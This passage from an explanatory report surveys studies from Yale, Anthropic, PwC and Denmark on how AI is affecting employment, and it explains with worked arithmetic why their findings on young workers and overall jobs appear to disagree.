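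The Budget Lab at Yale University (2025) found that the American mix of occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in earlier periods such as the arrival of the internet. Part of the change had begun before the release.

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. But they found that young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in those occupations, a result that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how the public sees their effect on jobs, though the finding about young people doesn't make its products look good.

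PwC is more optimistic. Its June 2026 report found that jobs and wages grew faster where AI automates part of the work (Hale, 2026, *AI is rapidly reshaping the skills employers want most from workers*). Kande also said that companies embracing AI are hiring more people (Hill, 2026, *PwC Global Chairman Pushes Back On AI Layoff Fears*). Even if they are, AI may not be the cause, since companies with rising sales can afford both new software and new staff.

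### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different groups of workers. If young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by only about 0.3%, a change that could easily go undetected in a national survey. It may not show up in unemployment figures either, because a graduate who can't find an office job may stay at university or work in a shop.

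A relative fall is also different from the number of jobs lost. Suppose employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 94 while employment in other jobs grows from 100 to 108. Employment in exposed jobs is then 13% lower than in other jobs, but only six exposed jobs have been lost. The rest of the gap comes from growth in the other jobs.

The age of the Danish study's data matters even more. The study measured people using chatbots in 2023 and 2024, not agents that can carry out a task themselves, so the small effects it found are a poor guide to what a company could do with agents in 2027.

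Executives expected some job losses even before the latest models came out. In *Firm Data on AI*, the economists' survey described earlier, they forecast that AI would reduce employment at their companies by 0.7% over three years. Employees in a separate survey expected a rise of 0.5%. The executives' forecast deserves more weight because they decide how many people to hire. However, 0.7% is an average across whole companies. A bank could cut its disputes team by a quarter and still reduce its total staff by less than 0.7%.
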